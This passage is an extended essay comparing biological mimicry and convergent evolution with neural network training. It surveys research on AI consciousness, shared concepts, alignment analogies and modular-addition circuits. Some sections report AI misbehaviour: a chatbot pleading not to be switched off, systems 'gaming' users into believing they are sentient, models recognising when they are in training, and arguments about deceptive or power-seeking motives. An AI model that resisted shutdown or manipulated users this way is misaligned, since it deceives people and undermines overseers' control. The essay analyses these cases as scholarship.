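Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues, in *The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System* (2003), found that the orchid and the female wasp produce the same compound, 2-ethyl-5-propylcyclohexan-1,3-dione, now called chiloglottone. *On the success of a swindle* (Schiestl, 2005) describes how they identified it. They separated each scent into its compounds and recorded how a male's antenna responded to each one. The antenna responded to chiloglottone from both the flower and the wasp.

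Field experiments confirmed that the males rely on this compound. When Schiestl and Peakall put synthetic chiloglottone on dummies, males tried to mate with them (*Two orchids attract different pollinators with the same floral odour compound*, 2005). Wong and Schiestl found that males could not tell the orchid's chemical cues from a female's (*How an orchid harms its pollinator*, 2002). Some related orchids need two compounds, which attract males only in a specific ratio (Franke, Ibarra and colleagues, *The discovery of 2,5-dialkylcyclohexan-1,3-diones*, 2009).

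The males are much less demanding about appearance. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025) report in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* that researchers working with this family of wasps commonly use a black bead, 4 millimetres across, in place of a female. Even the scent need not match completely. In *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals*, Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues found that a European orchid's overall scent blend differed significantly from the wasp's and mattered less than a few key compounds.

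The Australian orchid is also an exaggerated copy. *Floral evolution and pollinator mate choice in a sexually deceptive orchid* (Schiestl, 2004) found that the part of the flower that mimics a female is longer and broader than a real female, and that the flower produces on average ten times as much of the pheromone. Males prefer larger amounts. Selection rewards the flower for attracting males, so it favours an accurate copy only where accuracy attracts them best.

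### How deep the resemblance goes

In mimicry, resemblance goes as deep as the observer's test, and only along the dimensions that the observer tests. Suppose that a mimic has traits x₁, x₂ and so on, and that an observer's reaction depends on a measurement m of those traits. If the mimic's fitness W depends only on that reaction, the effect of a small change in trait i is

∂W/∂xᵢ = (dW/dm) × (∂m/∂xᵢ)

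The last term is zero for any trait that does not affect the measurement, so selection through this observer cannot make that trait match the copied species. For example, a toad that cannot see the spider's short pauses exerts no pressure to remove them. Fitness W may also peak at a trait value the copied species does not have, as it does for the orchid's pheromone.

Tests can become stricter, because mimicry favours predators that can tell mimics from the species they copy, and these predators in turn favour better mimics. Observers can also start using other cues. Wong and Schiestl found that male wasps learned to avoid places where orchids grew, even though they could not distinguish the orchids' scent from that of female wasps.

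Parts that selection doesn't test can still match for other reasons, such as shared ancestry or a lack of alternatives. Catmint and pea aphids both make nepetalactone, which repels insects that eat the plant and serves as a sex pheromone in the aphid. Scossa and colleagues point out that both make it through the same series of intermediate compounds, using unrelated genes. *Biosynthesis of iridoid sex pheromones in aphids* reports that the enzymes evolved independently, in some cases from different protein families. Insects that detect only the finished compound could not have selected for the same intermediates, so there were probably few good chemical routes to it.

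### What next-word prediction rewards

Training a language model to predict human text is also selection for resemblance. Suppose that writers continue a certain passage with word w a fraction q(w) of the time, and that the model gives that word a probability of p(w). Since the loss for each token is −log p, the average loss is

L = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

which is lowest when p(w) = q(w) for every word. The best possible predictor therefore gives each continuation the probability with which people actually write it.

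This holds even when people are wrong. If 90% of writers in some context name Sacramento as the capital of California and 10% name Los Angeles, a model that gives those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives Sacramento 99% and Los Angeles 1% has a higher loss, 0.47, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model can learn that Sacramento is the capital, but that knowledge lowers its loss only as far as it helps predict what people write.

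In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) describe similarity to human text as the only target of selection in this stage of training. The model's answers would change if only the texts changed, but not if only the world did.

The test is extremely detailed because it scores the probability the network assigns to every token in a vast body of writing. But it measures only text, so like the male wasp's antenna, it can be precise about that and still miss everything else, including how the network arrives at its probabilities.

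Shared errors are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism in language models than in animals, because training rewards a model for predicting the mistakes people make in writing. When crows and monkeys confuse similar numbers of dots, the match is informative because neither species gained anything by making the other's mistakes. Stronger evidence would be a model sharing a human limitation that its training text did not reveal.

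In later training, developers may reward humanlike answers, which strengthens the pressure to resemble people, but they also reward correct answers and successful actions. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models are no longer pure mimics, but argue that the core abilities still come from predicting text. They say their argument would no longer apply to a model trained mainly by acting in the world. Mimicry explains less of an ability the more that ability depends on that kind of training.

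### The mimicry argument

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober use this account of training to argue against inferring consciousness, the capacity for experiences such as pain, from a machine's human-like behaviour. They define mimicry in terms of an observable feature that normally indicates a second feature. The mimic has the observable feature because of how a receiver reacts to the resemblance, which can be true even if the mimic lacks the second feature.

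| Mimic | What the receiver detects | What it normally indicates | Does the mimic have that? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant-mimicking spider | An ant-like shape and way of moving | An ant's defences | No |
| Orchid | A pheromone | A female wasp ready to mate | No |
| Toy that says "hello" | A greeting | An intention to greet | No |
| Language model | Human-like text | Human knowledge and feelings | The text alone cannot settle it |

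They argue that a mimic's resemblance is not normally enough to infer the further feature, and that many AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in people, so we cannot infer consciousness in those systems from such features. If training would produce the same friendly message whether or not a system felt friendly, the message should not change our estimate of the odds that it does.

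The argument does not show that these systems lack consciousness. A parrot that copies its flock's call usually belongs to the flock, but we need evidence other than the call to know that.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if aliens built spacecraft, cooperated and communicated, we should assume by default that they were conscious, because it would be a strange stroke of luck for humans to be among the few such species that are. The aliens' behaviour would have evolved independently, so imitation of humans could not explain it. Equally impressive behaviour from a robot would be weaker evidence if it came from imitating humans.

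*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view of a perfect mimic. It argues that if a machine matched a conscious being on every empirical measure, treating the two differently on the basis of those measures would be inconsistent. This is a good objection to anyone who accepts behaviour as proof in people but rejects the same behaviour in machines without giving a reason. Schwitzgebel and Pober do give a reason, which is that the behaviour has a different history. A match on every measure would also have to include what happens inside the machine, which is far more than matching human text.

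### The gaming problem

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, who study animal sentience (the capacity to feel), raised a related difficulty, which they call the *gaming problem*, in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. In an extract published by YFile (2023), they define gaming as non-sentient systems using human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that the systems are sentient. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

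Their example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed might have feelings. Its output included pleas not to be switched off. A person's report of fear is evidence of feeling, but LaMDA's training data contained many such reports. The data also contained discussions of what an AI would have to do to convince people that it was sentient, whereas an injured animal guards its wound without knowing which behaviours scientists count as signs of pain.

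In another extract, published by LSE (2023), Andrews and Birch note that persuading users it is sentient could serve many of a system's objectives, even if the system felt nothing.

One response is to look for signs of sentience in a system's internal structure. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later paper by Birch, agrees that tests should include such signs, but adds that chatbots may or may not be conscious even if people believe they are for mistaken reasons. Internal signs have the advantage that training a system to predict text does not directly reward them, though they would lose some of that advantage if developers began training systems to display them.

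### When imitation requires the real thing

The best reply to the mimicry argument, which Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss themselves, is that some tests are too hard to pass by superficial means. If a butterfly could most easily grow a toxic species' wing pattern by producing a toxin, that species' mimics would be toxic too. Similarly, the obvious way for a system to behave reliably as if it had long-term memory is to have it.

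Human text is a demanding test because it is so varied. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a network to store. It has to find regularities that also hold in passages it has never seen, and many of those regularities come from whatever produced the text.

Arithmetic is a simple example. There are about 10²⁰ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, too many to memorize, so a network that reliably predicts their products must use some method of multiplying. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the richer example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model would have to make sense of the plot and the clues. A model that predicts many authors well may similarly have to work out what each author knows,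 believes and is trying to do.

This reply weakens any claim that imitation must be shallow. But the pressure toward deeper understanding is uneven, because the loss averages over all the text. If a deeper understanding improves the prediction of only one token in a million, even a large improvement barely changes the average. A simple rule of thumb that helps a little on every page may lower the loss more. A network could therefore develop a deep understanding of common problems and rely on shortcuts for rare ones.

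Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that language models may have acquired some human-like internal states, but they argue that anyone who claims this needs either direct evidence of the states or an argument that the models could not produce their text without them. The second kind of argument is strong for multiplication but much weaker for feelings, because no one has shown that a system must feel fear to predict what a frightened person will write.

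### Whether a model must work like what it models

Even a predictor that captures the causes of human text may not work as a human does. In the 1870s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that predicted tides using wheels and pulleys. It added up a series of regular oscillations:

h(t) = h₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt + φᵢ)

Here h is the height of the water at time t and h₀ is its average. Each wheel turned at the rate ωᵢ of one tidal cycle. The main lunar cycle lasts about 12.4 hours and the main solar one 12 hours. The sizes Aᵢ and timings φᵢ came from the port's past records.

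The tide-predicting machine's structure matched the causes of the tide at one level of description, and only as far as predicting ordinary tides required. It had parts that corresponded to the effects of the moon and the sun, because those effects shaped the tide records. It had no part that corresponded to the friction of the seabed, whose influence was included in the fitted numbers. It also could not predict a storm surge, because the weather was not one of its cycles.

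The same reasoning sets a minimum on what a language model must encode. If a network assigns different probabilities to the next word after two passages, its internal activity must differ between them. A good predictor therefore has to encode, in some form, the differences between writers that affect their words, such as their language or expertise. It does not have to encode them as a brain does, and the loss does not reward it for distinguishing an angry person from a novelist who would write the same words.

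Writing text and predicting it are also different tasks. A person writes one continuation, drawing on a single set of memories and aims, while a language model has to estimate the probability of every continuation across all kinds of writers. Prediction may be so hard that few mechanisms do it well, but those need not be the ones that people use to write.

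## Applying the biology to trained neural networks

The animals, plants and microbes compared so far all adapted through changes in their genes. Neural networks have no genes, so anyone who applies this evidence to them has to decide which parts of training correspond to which parts of evolution, and each of the usual pairings is imperfect.

| Evolution | Training | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
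| Selection pressure | Training objective | Developers choose the objective and can change it |
| Environment | Training data | Organisms alter their surroundings, but a network learning to predict text does not alter the text |
| Ancestry | Architecture and starting weights | Random starting weights contain no adaptations |
| Mutation | Gradient step | Mutations are random, while a gradient step follows the direction that reduces the loss fastest |
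| Genome | Weights | A genome directs the growth of a brain, which then learns, while the weights do the computing themselves |

Ancestry has the loosest counterpart in neural networks. A network's architecture, the fixed plan of its layers and connections, limits which mechanisms can form, much as having a backbone limits how a swimmer can be built. A network trained from random starting weights inherits nothing that an earlier model learned. Continuing to train a finished network is much closer to biological descent, because the new version starts with everything the old one had learned.

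A gradient step lowers the loss far more than a random mutation of the same size typically changes it. A small change d in the weights changes the loss by about g · d, where g lists the slopes ∂L/∂w for all N weights. A gradient step points directly against g. A random step of the same length is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, and its effect is typically smaller by a factor of √N, which is about 32,000 for a billion weights.

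Chance therefore has different effects in the two processes. Populations often diverge because different useful mutations happen to spread first, whereas training runs diverge because they start from different weights or receive the data in a different order. Orr's formula describes competition between mutations, so it has no direct equivalent in training.

### Pope's objection

Some alignment researchers predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that would cause current safety methods to fail. They often point out that human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very quickly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this history is not evidence about AI, because the jump had a cause that AI training lacks.

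Evolution changes the genome slightly each generation, and each brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain makes only two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and in most species nearly all of that learning dies with the animal. Human culture passes some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training billions of short-lived learners and deleting each one, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

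Pope makes a related objection to the common use of contraception as an example of a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. In that example, evolution trained people to reproduce, and modern life exposed the flaw. Pope instead compares ancestral and modern humans to two separate training runs on different data, because each brain learns afresh.

Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better analogy for training than evolution is, while adding that this is a very low bar. The argument is about sudden progress and goals, not whether separately trained systems share mechanisms, but it affects which biological evidence is relevant. A crow's behaviour depends on both its genes and what it has learned, whereas a mutation in a haemoglobin gene changes the protein directly.

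Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* draws the comparison differently, matching gradient descent to evolution and human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from the text it is given without changing its weights. A trained model's weights then correspond to what a baby inherits, rather than to what an adult has learned, as in Pope's comparison. A language model starts with neither, so its training has to supply some substitute for both.

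*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders because developers choose both the data and the behaviour they reward. The essay also says the comparison is imperfect, because breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every batch of examples.

Some biological lessons apply regardless of which analogy is best. Any process that searched for a compact underwater lens would face the same optics as fish and squid. Other lessons depend on how the search works. For example, stickleback populations often reuse the same version of *Eda* because they inherited it from marine ancestors, but networks with separate random starts have no comparable shared inheritance.

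### Which biological case fits a language model

How closely two networks are "related" depends on what they have in common.

| Pair | Design and training method | Starting point | Source of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two models trained further from one finished model | Same | The same trained weights | Different later data |
| Two training runs of one architecture | Same | Different random weights | The same text |
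| A model trained on human text and one trained on alien text | Same | Different random weights | Text from different civilisations |
| A language model and a person | Different | Random weights, and a brain built with human genes | Overlapping text, plus a body and a social life for the person |

Two models trained further from the same finished model are like young stickleback populations that inherited the same allele. If the models share a mechanism, they probably both got it from the earlier model. Two separate training runs of one architecture are more like close relatives that share no useful alleles but still develop in much the same way. A mechanism found in both runs shows what the architecture, training method and text can produce together, but not which of the three was responsible.

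*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* asks whether a model trained on an alien internet would think like the aliens or use much the same mechanisms as our own models. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it by changing the training text while keeping the architecture fixed, or by changing the architecture while keeping the text fixed.

A person and a language model are like very distant lineages that share part of an environment, but they don't share even inherited genes, as squid and human eyes or bird and mammal brains do. Catmint and pea aphids may be a better parallel, since they make the same compound through the same intermediate steps with unrelated genes. A model could likewise use entirely different parts to go through the same steps as a person.

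Models and humans also share less of their environment than "human data" suggests. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read, while a child learns to talk from people who respond to what the child does. "Learned from human data" may describe models as coarsely as "lives in sulfide springs" described the livebearing fishes.

### Why the gene-reuse figures do not carry over

Conte and colleagues estimated gene reuse at 0.32 and 0.55, but these figures are not estimates of the chance that a language model shares a mechanism with people.

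Biologists can identify a gene in two species as the same gene because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Units in separately trained networks have no common ancestor. Their positions don't identify them either, because we can reorder a layer's ten different units, along with their connections, in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. Researchers therefore have to match units by what they do, and the number of matches depends on how strict the matching criterion is.

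Overlap between two sets of changed parts is also less informative for neural networks than for genomes. Adaptation often involves a small fraction of an organism's thousands of genes, so it is informative when the same gene changes in two lineages. Training changes nearly every weight, so two networks with the same design would have almost complete overlap in changed weights, even if one learned chess and the other learned French.

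The size of the genome may also encourage reuse in a way that has no close counterpart in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity, discuss this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters. Each is one of four possible letters, or two bits, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Evolution has to shape an entire brain within that limit, and each inborn feature has to fit into a handful of genes.

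Gradient descent adjusts all the weights directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about a thousand times as much as the genome. This difference shows how much less room evolution has for separate solutions to separate problems, although storage size does not measure how much was learned through evolution or training.

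The genetic evidence supports only comparative claims about neural networks. Two searches are more likely to find the same mechanism when few mechanisms can do the job, or when the searches start from similar places and work in similar ways. The evidence doesn't provide a percentage for either effect in a network.

### Convergence as a tool in alignment research

In 2023, the alignment researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed using convergent evolution to learn about future AI. They imagined scientists from another universe who had 3D models of Earth's animals and some of their evolutionary history, but knew nothing about our physics. From the shapes of sharks and dolphins, these scientists might work out something about how water resists movement. Kulveit and Hadshar think we are in a similar position with intelligence. If very different lineages keep evolving the same feature,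 the pressure behind it may also apply to AI.

Their candidates included agency, intelligence, the joining of single cells into larger organisms and, more speculatively, sentience. They argued that evolution has produced ways to control movement and process information as well as build bodies, so some of those that evolved repeatedly could be relevant to software.

This method requires that a trait arose independently several times. Kulveit and Hadshar give hooves as a counterexample, since hooves are common but, by their account, come from a single common ancestor. Current language models pose a similar problem because most use variants of one architecture and learn from much of the same text. A trait found in 20 such models is much weaker evidence of a deep selection pressure than one that evolved in 20 separate lineages.

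In another 2023 post, Kulveit's research group examined what convergence depends on. Trees have evolved many times, but always from vascular plants, which have tissues that carry water and sugars. Vascular plants evolved only once. Trees are therefore convergent among vascular plants, but contingent on those plants having evolved. The answer also depends on how a tree is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, tree ferns do not count, and trees depend on a narrower group, the seed plants.

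The post applied the same reasoning to *situational awareness*, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use. Such awareness might arise readily only in systems that learn from the results of their own actions. If so, developers could prevent it more reliably by removing that feedback than by looking for signs of awareness and training them away.

One reader questioned how much we can infer from a feature that evolved only once. The first plants with vascular tissue might have spread so fast that they prevented other lineages from evolving it independently. Vascular tissue could then have been very likely to evolve, even though the record contains only one origin.

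### Natural and convergent abstractions

An *abstraction* is a summary that leaves out detail, such as "apple" or "temperature". John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the world itself makes some summaries better than others. Let X be a system in full detail and Y be things far away from it. A summary S(X) keeps everything relevant to Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature, volume and quantity are nearly enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston. According to the hypothesis, such small summaries are common, many kinds of mind learn the same ones, and people use them in everyday thought. If this is right, an AI would share many of our concepts even if it had never learned from human text.

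Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes the weaker claim that learners converge on similar abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but that the match may disappear if their architecture or training changes. One very general pressure is to save memory and computation. Kulveit estimates that describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers. Treating it as one solid object reduces that to a few, such as its position and speed, so almost any learner that deals with apples should arrive at something like the concept "object".

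Minds need more in common to share some concepts than others. Kulveit expects aliens in our universe to discover arithmetic and geometry. Those living at roughly our scale might also have concepts like containers and tools, but they would probably need to study Earth or learn from human data to share our ideas of money and promises.

Image classifiers usually label photographs as people do, but this match can be fragile. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels in a photo of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster. Classifiers that process an image at several resolutions make more human-like mistakes, which suggests to Kulveit that whether a classifier learns human-like concepts depends partly on its architecture.

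If a person and a model share a concept, it could be a natural abstraction or a result of convergence. Telling these apart requires learners that have less in common, such as networks trained on different kinds of sensory input or for different objectives. A natural abstraction should still appear in these networks, while a convergent concept may not.

Several readers were not persuaded that the two ideas differ. One pointed out that wings evolve repeatedly because physics limits how anything can fly, so convergence and the structure of the world are aspects of the same phenomenon. Another thought the hypothesis would be interesting only if the shared pressures were nearly universal, such as pressures to predict well and to save resources. If learners need much more than that in common, we can learn little about minds in general from a match between them.

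A longer exchange concerned what makes things similar. One commenter pointed out that colours close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue and brightness. Two learners could therefore group things the same way only because they describe them the same way. Another commenter replied that information theory can identify the hidden causes behind data without relying on any one way of measuring distance. The first commenter was not convinced that this had been shown to pick out a uniquely natural set of concepts.

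Commenters on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth's plan for experiments on the idea, raised more basic doubts. People have very similar brains, but different cultures and academic fields use different abstractions. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, track an imagined reference island against the stars, a method so unlike Western charts that some anthropologists mistook the island for an emergency refuge. One reader thought "tree" was more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice", because justice probably depends on human social instincts and their particular history.

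Values most affect what a mind stores when it cannot keep every relevant detail. Suppose berries are red or blue and, independently, safe or poisonous, and an animal can remember only one of these facts about each berry. An animal that eats the berries should remember which are poisonous, while one that uses them for display should remember their colours. If each animal had room for both facts, the two could store the same information.

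Wentworth accepts that people learn only the abstractions they need, so islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. That would help explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples. The claim is more plausible for snow than for justice, since people who use the word "justice" fluently can disagree for years about what it covers.

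### The Umwelt hypothesis

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about why artificial networks and brains sometimes have similar representations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) attributes the similarity to overlapping constraints. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, data and training objective.

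Bosch and colleagues contrast this with universality, the view that all capable systems approach one best representation of reality. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the best-known version. If it is right, differences between systems should mostly be errors or signs of incomplete learning. They point out that many differences are systematic, and that those between species are often useful. Mantis shrimps, for example, have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. Standard vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on shape.

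Existing networks also share much of the human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it. They learn from photographs that people took and categories that people named, and engineers borrowed some features of their architecture from the visual system. Bosch and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may have found one cluster of similar systems and mistaken it for a universal pattern. They propose testing networks with more varied designs and data, including data about smell and echolocation, to find out where the similarity ends.

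Systematic differences are good evidence against the claim that everything converges, but they don't rule out weaker forms of universality. Bosch and colleagues accept that some features, such as the presence of a solid obstacle, may be represented by all animals. A network that is too small could also make systematic errors that serve no purpose. And researchers could use "overlapping constraints" to explain almost any result afterwards, unless they say beforehand which constraints should matter. The study of sulfide-spring fishes shows that researchers can test such explanations by measuring the constraints directly.

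### Whether an AI's motives would be human-like

A model can predict what honest people write without being honest itself. Researchers disagree about how often the concepts a model learns from human text will also become its motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the motives to be alien because of the genome bottleneck. Our ancestors benefited from seeming friendly. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to when deception is safe, so evolution often produced a simpler solution, people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it needs that shortcut less. They add that a model can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they make a similar point about robot arms, which work without blood.

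They accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, so their argument depends on that bias being much weaker than evolution's. They do not measure the difference. The bottleneck also limits only what people inherit. People learn many of their values from others over a lifetime, through the billions of updates that Pope describes, and this learning is more like training.

Others think that training on human text makes human-like motives more likely. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that no genome contains the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model can explain that concept and many others that people care about. Later training can connect such concepts to behaviour. For example, a model can learn to recognise a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question it. The essay acknowledges that understanding a value does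 not guarantee acting on it.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* questions the analogy between evolution and AI training. If fitness only measures how strongly selection favours particular traits, contraception does not show that evolution failed to produce what it selected for. The essay concludes that, as far as the analogy holds, AIs should be more likely to do what their training selected for. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the chapter on alien motives in Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains almost no empirical research on current models.

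*Dialogue* is an exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of good. In it, the researcher known as davidad takes the most optimistic view, arguing that models somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 grasped what it means to be good and no longer merely mirrored human values. Kulveit considers this possible but worries that a model's concept of good could match ours in ordinary cases, as an image classifier's concept of an apple does, and then diverge from ours under strong optimisation. Good behaviour in ordinary cases would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

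Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), finds the evidence mixed. Models learn human concepts early in training, before developers shape their behaviour, so those concepts are more likely to structure their motives. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not build their motives around it. Models also often behave well in situations somewhat unlike those in training. But Carlsmith finds some models' written reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look strange if we understood them properly.

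Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what follows if an AI's motives are alien. An AI that pursued its own long-term goals without limit would need almost exactly the right goals, because extreme optimisation could turn a small error into a disaster. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to deceive people or seize power. Such an AI needs to refuse only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and it could do so for reasons that no human would have. Carlsmith again draws a comparison with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though they do not see as people do.

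Under this proposal, an AI's motives have to meet a lower standard, but how they carry over to new situations matters more. Carlsmith accepts that it will be harder to predict how strange motives apply in untested cases. Carlsmith also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans, and wants any period of reliance to be short.

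## Whether separately trained networks share mechanisms

Researchers can train the same small network a hundred times and look inside every copy, whereas they cannot rerun evolution. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and unit's activity during training. They can also choose what differs between two runs, such as the random starting weights, the data or the architecture.

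### Two ways to add on a clock face

Much of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers often use 59 instead of 12, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. They train a network on some of the sums and test it on the rest. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solved this task. Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar transformers could learn a different method.

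Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, and the number at 30° is 1. The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, (cos x, sin x), so it has to add angles through identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

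This means multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can do that.

The *pizza* algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers. The coordinates of 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the 15° direction from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite one. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and each of the other 11 answers has its own line. The lines divide the disc like slices of pizza. To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

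Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network picks the highest:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the exact centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish an answer of 8 from one of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three. In the single-circle tests, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

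The network's architecture largely determined which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting, α, that controlled how much attention could depend on the input. At α = 0, attention is fixed and so cannot multiply, and networks learned the pizza algorithm. At α = 1, which is an ordinary transformer, they mostly learned the clock algorithm. The switch between the two was sharp and occurred at a higher α in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the ReLU layers more than it helps attention.

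Many networks used neither method in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

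The networks use looser clues. Each unit's activity rises and falls in a wave as the numbers go round the circle, so the unit is active for a group of neighbouring answers that includes the right one. Units with another frequency are active for a different group, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues proved that a network with m random frequencies gives the right answer a lead of at least δm over every wrong one, with probability at least ρ, if

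m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the size of the circle. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for n = 59, and eight are enough for n = 5,900. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

In this sense, the networks share a general strategy. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits carrying it out can be very different, much as diving moles and shrews raised the charge on myoglobin through different amino acid changes.

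An overlapping team has since made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, describe the input to each first-layer unit as

cos(θₐ + φ₁) + cos(θ_b + φ₂)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that the unit has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the activity of all units with the same frequency depends on only two quantities, cos θₐ + cos θ_b and sin θₐ + sin θ_b. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the activity keeps both positions separate and forms a doughnut shape, or torus.

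In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly always equal or almost equal in both kinds of transformer, including the kind thought to learn the clock. Even in a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, two quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of units. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed the torus instead, and the pizza's disc is a flattened version of that torus.

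These results concern the shape of the activity, and two networks can use activity of the same shape differently. Zhong and colleagues had also found a difference between the networks that remains despite the shared disc. In the pizza network, a small change to the first number's coordinates affected the scores in almost the same way as a small change to the second's (a similarity of 99%), but in the clock network the similarity was 33%.

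Networks that rely on the same kind of mechanism can still give quite different scores. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained in the same way from different random starts had scores that correlated at only 0.446, and changing the learning rule made little further difference. In every run, removing a network's strongest frequencies reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones did. All the networks therefore depended on a few frequencies, and the modest correlation may mean that each used its own set.

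### Equal scores, different generalization

A network can answer every training question correctly without having learned to add. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that quickly memorise the sums in the training set but do little better than chance on new sums for thousands of steps, then suddenly become almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Training accuracy is nearly the same before and after the sudden improvement.

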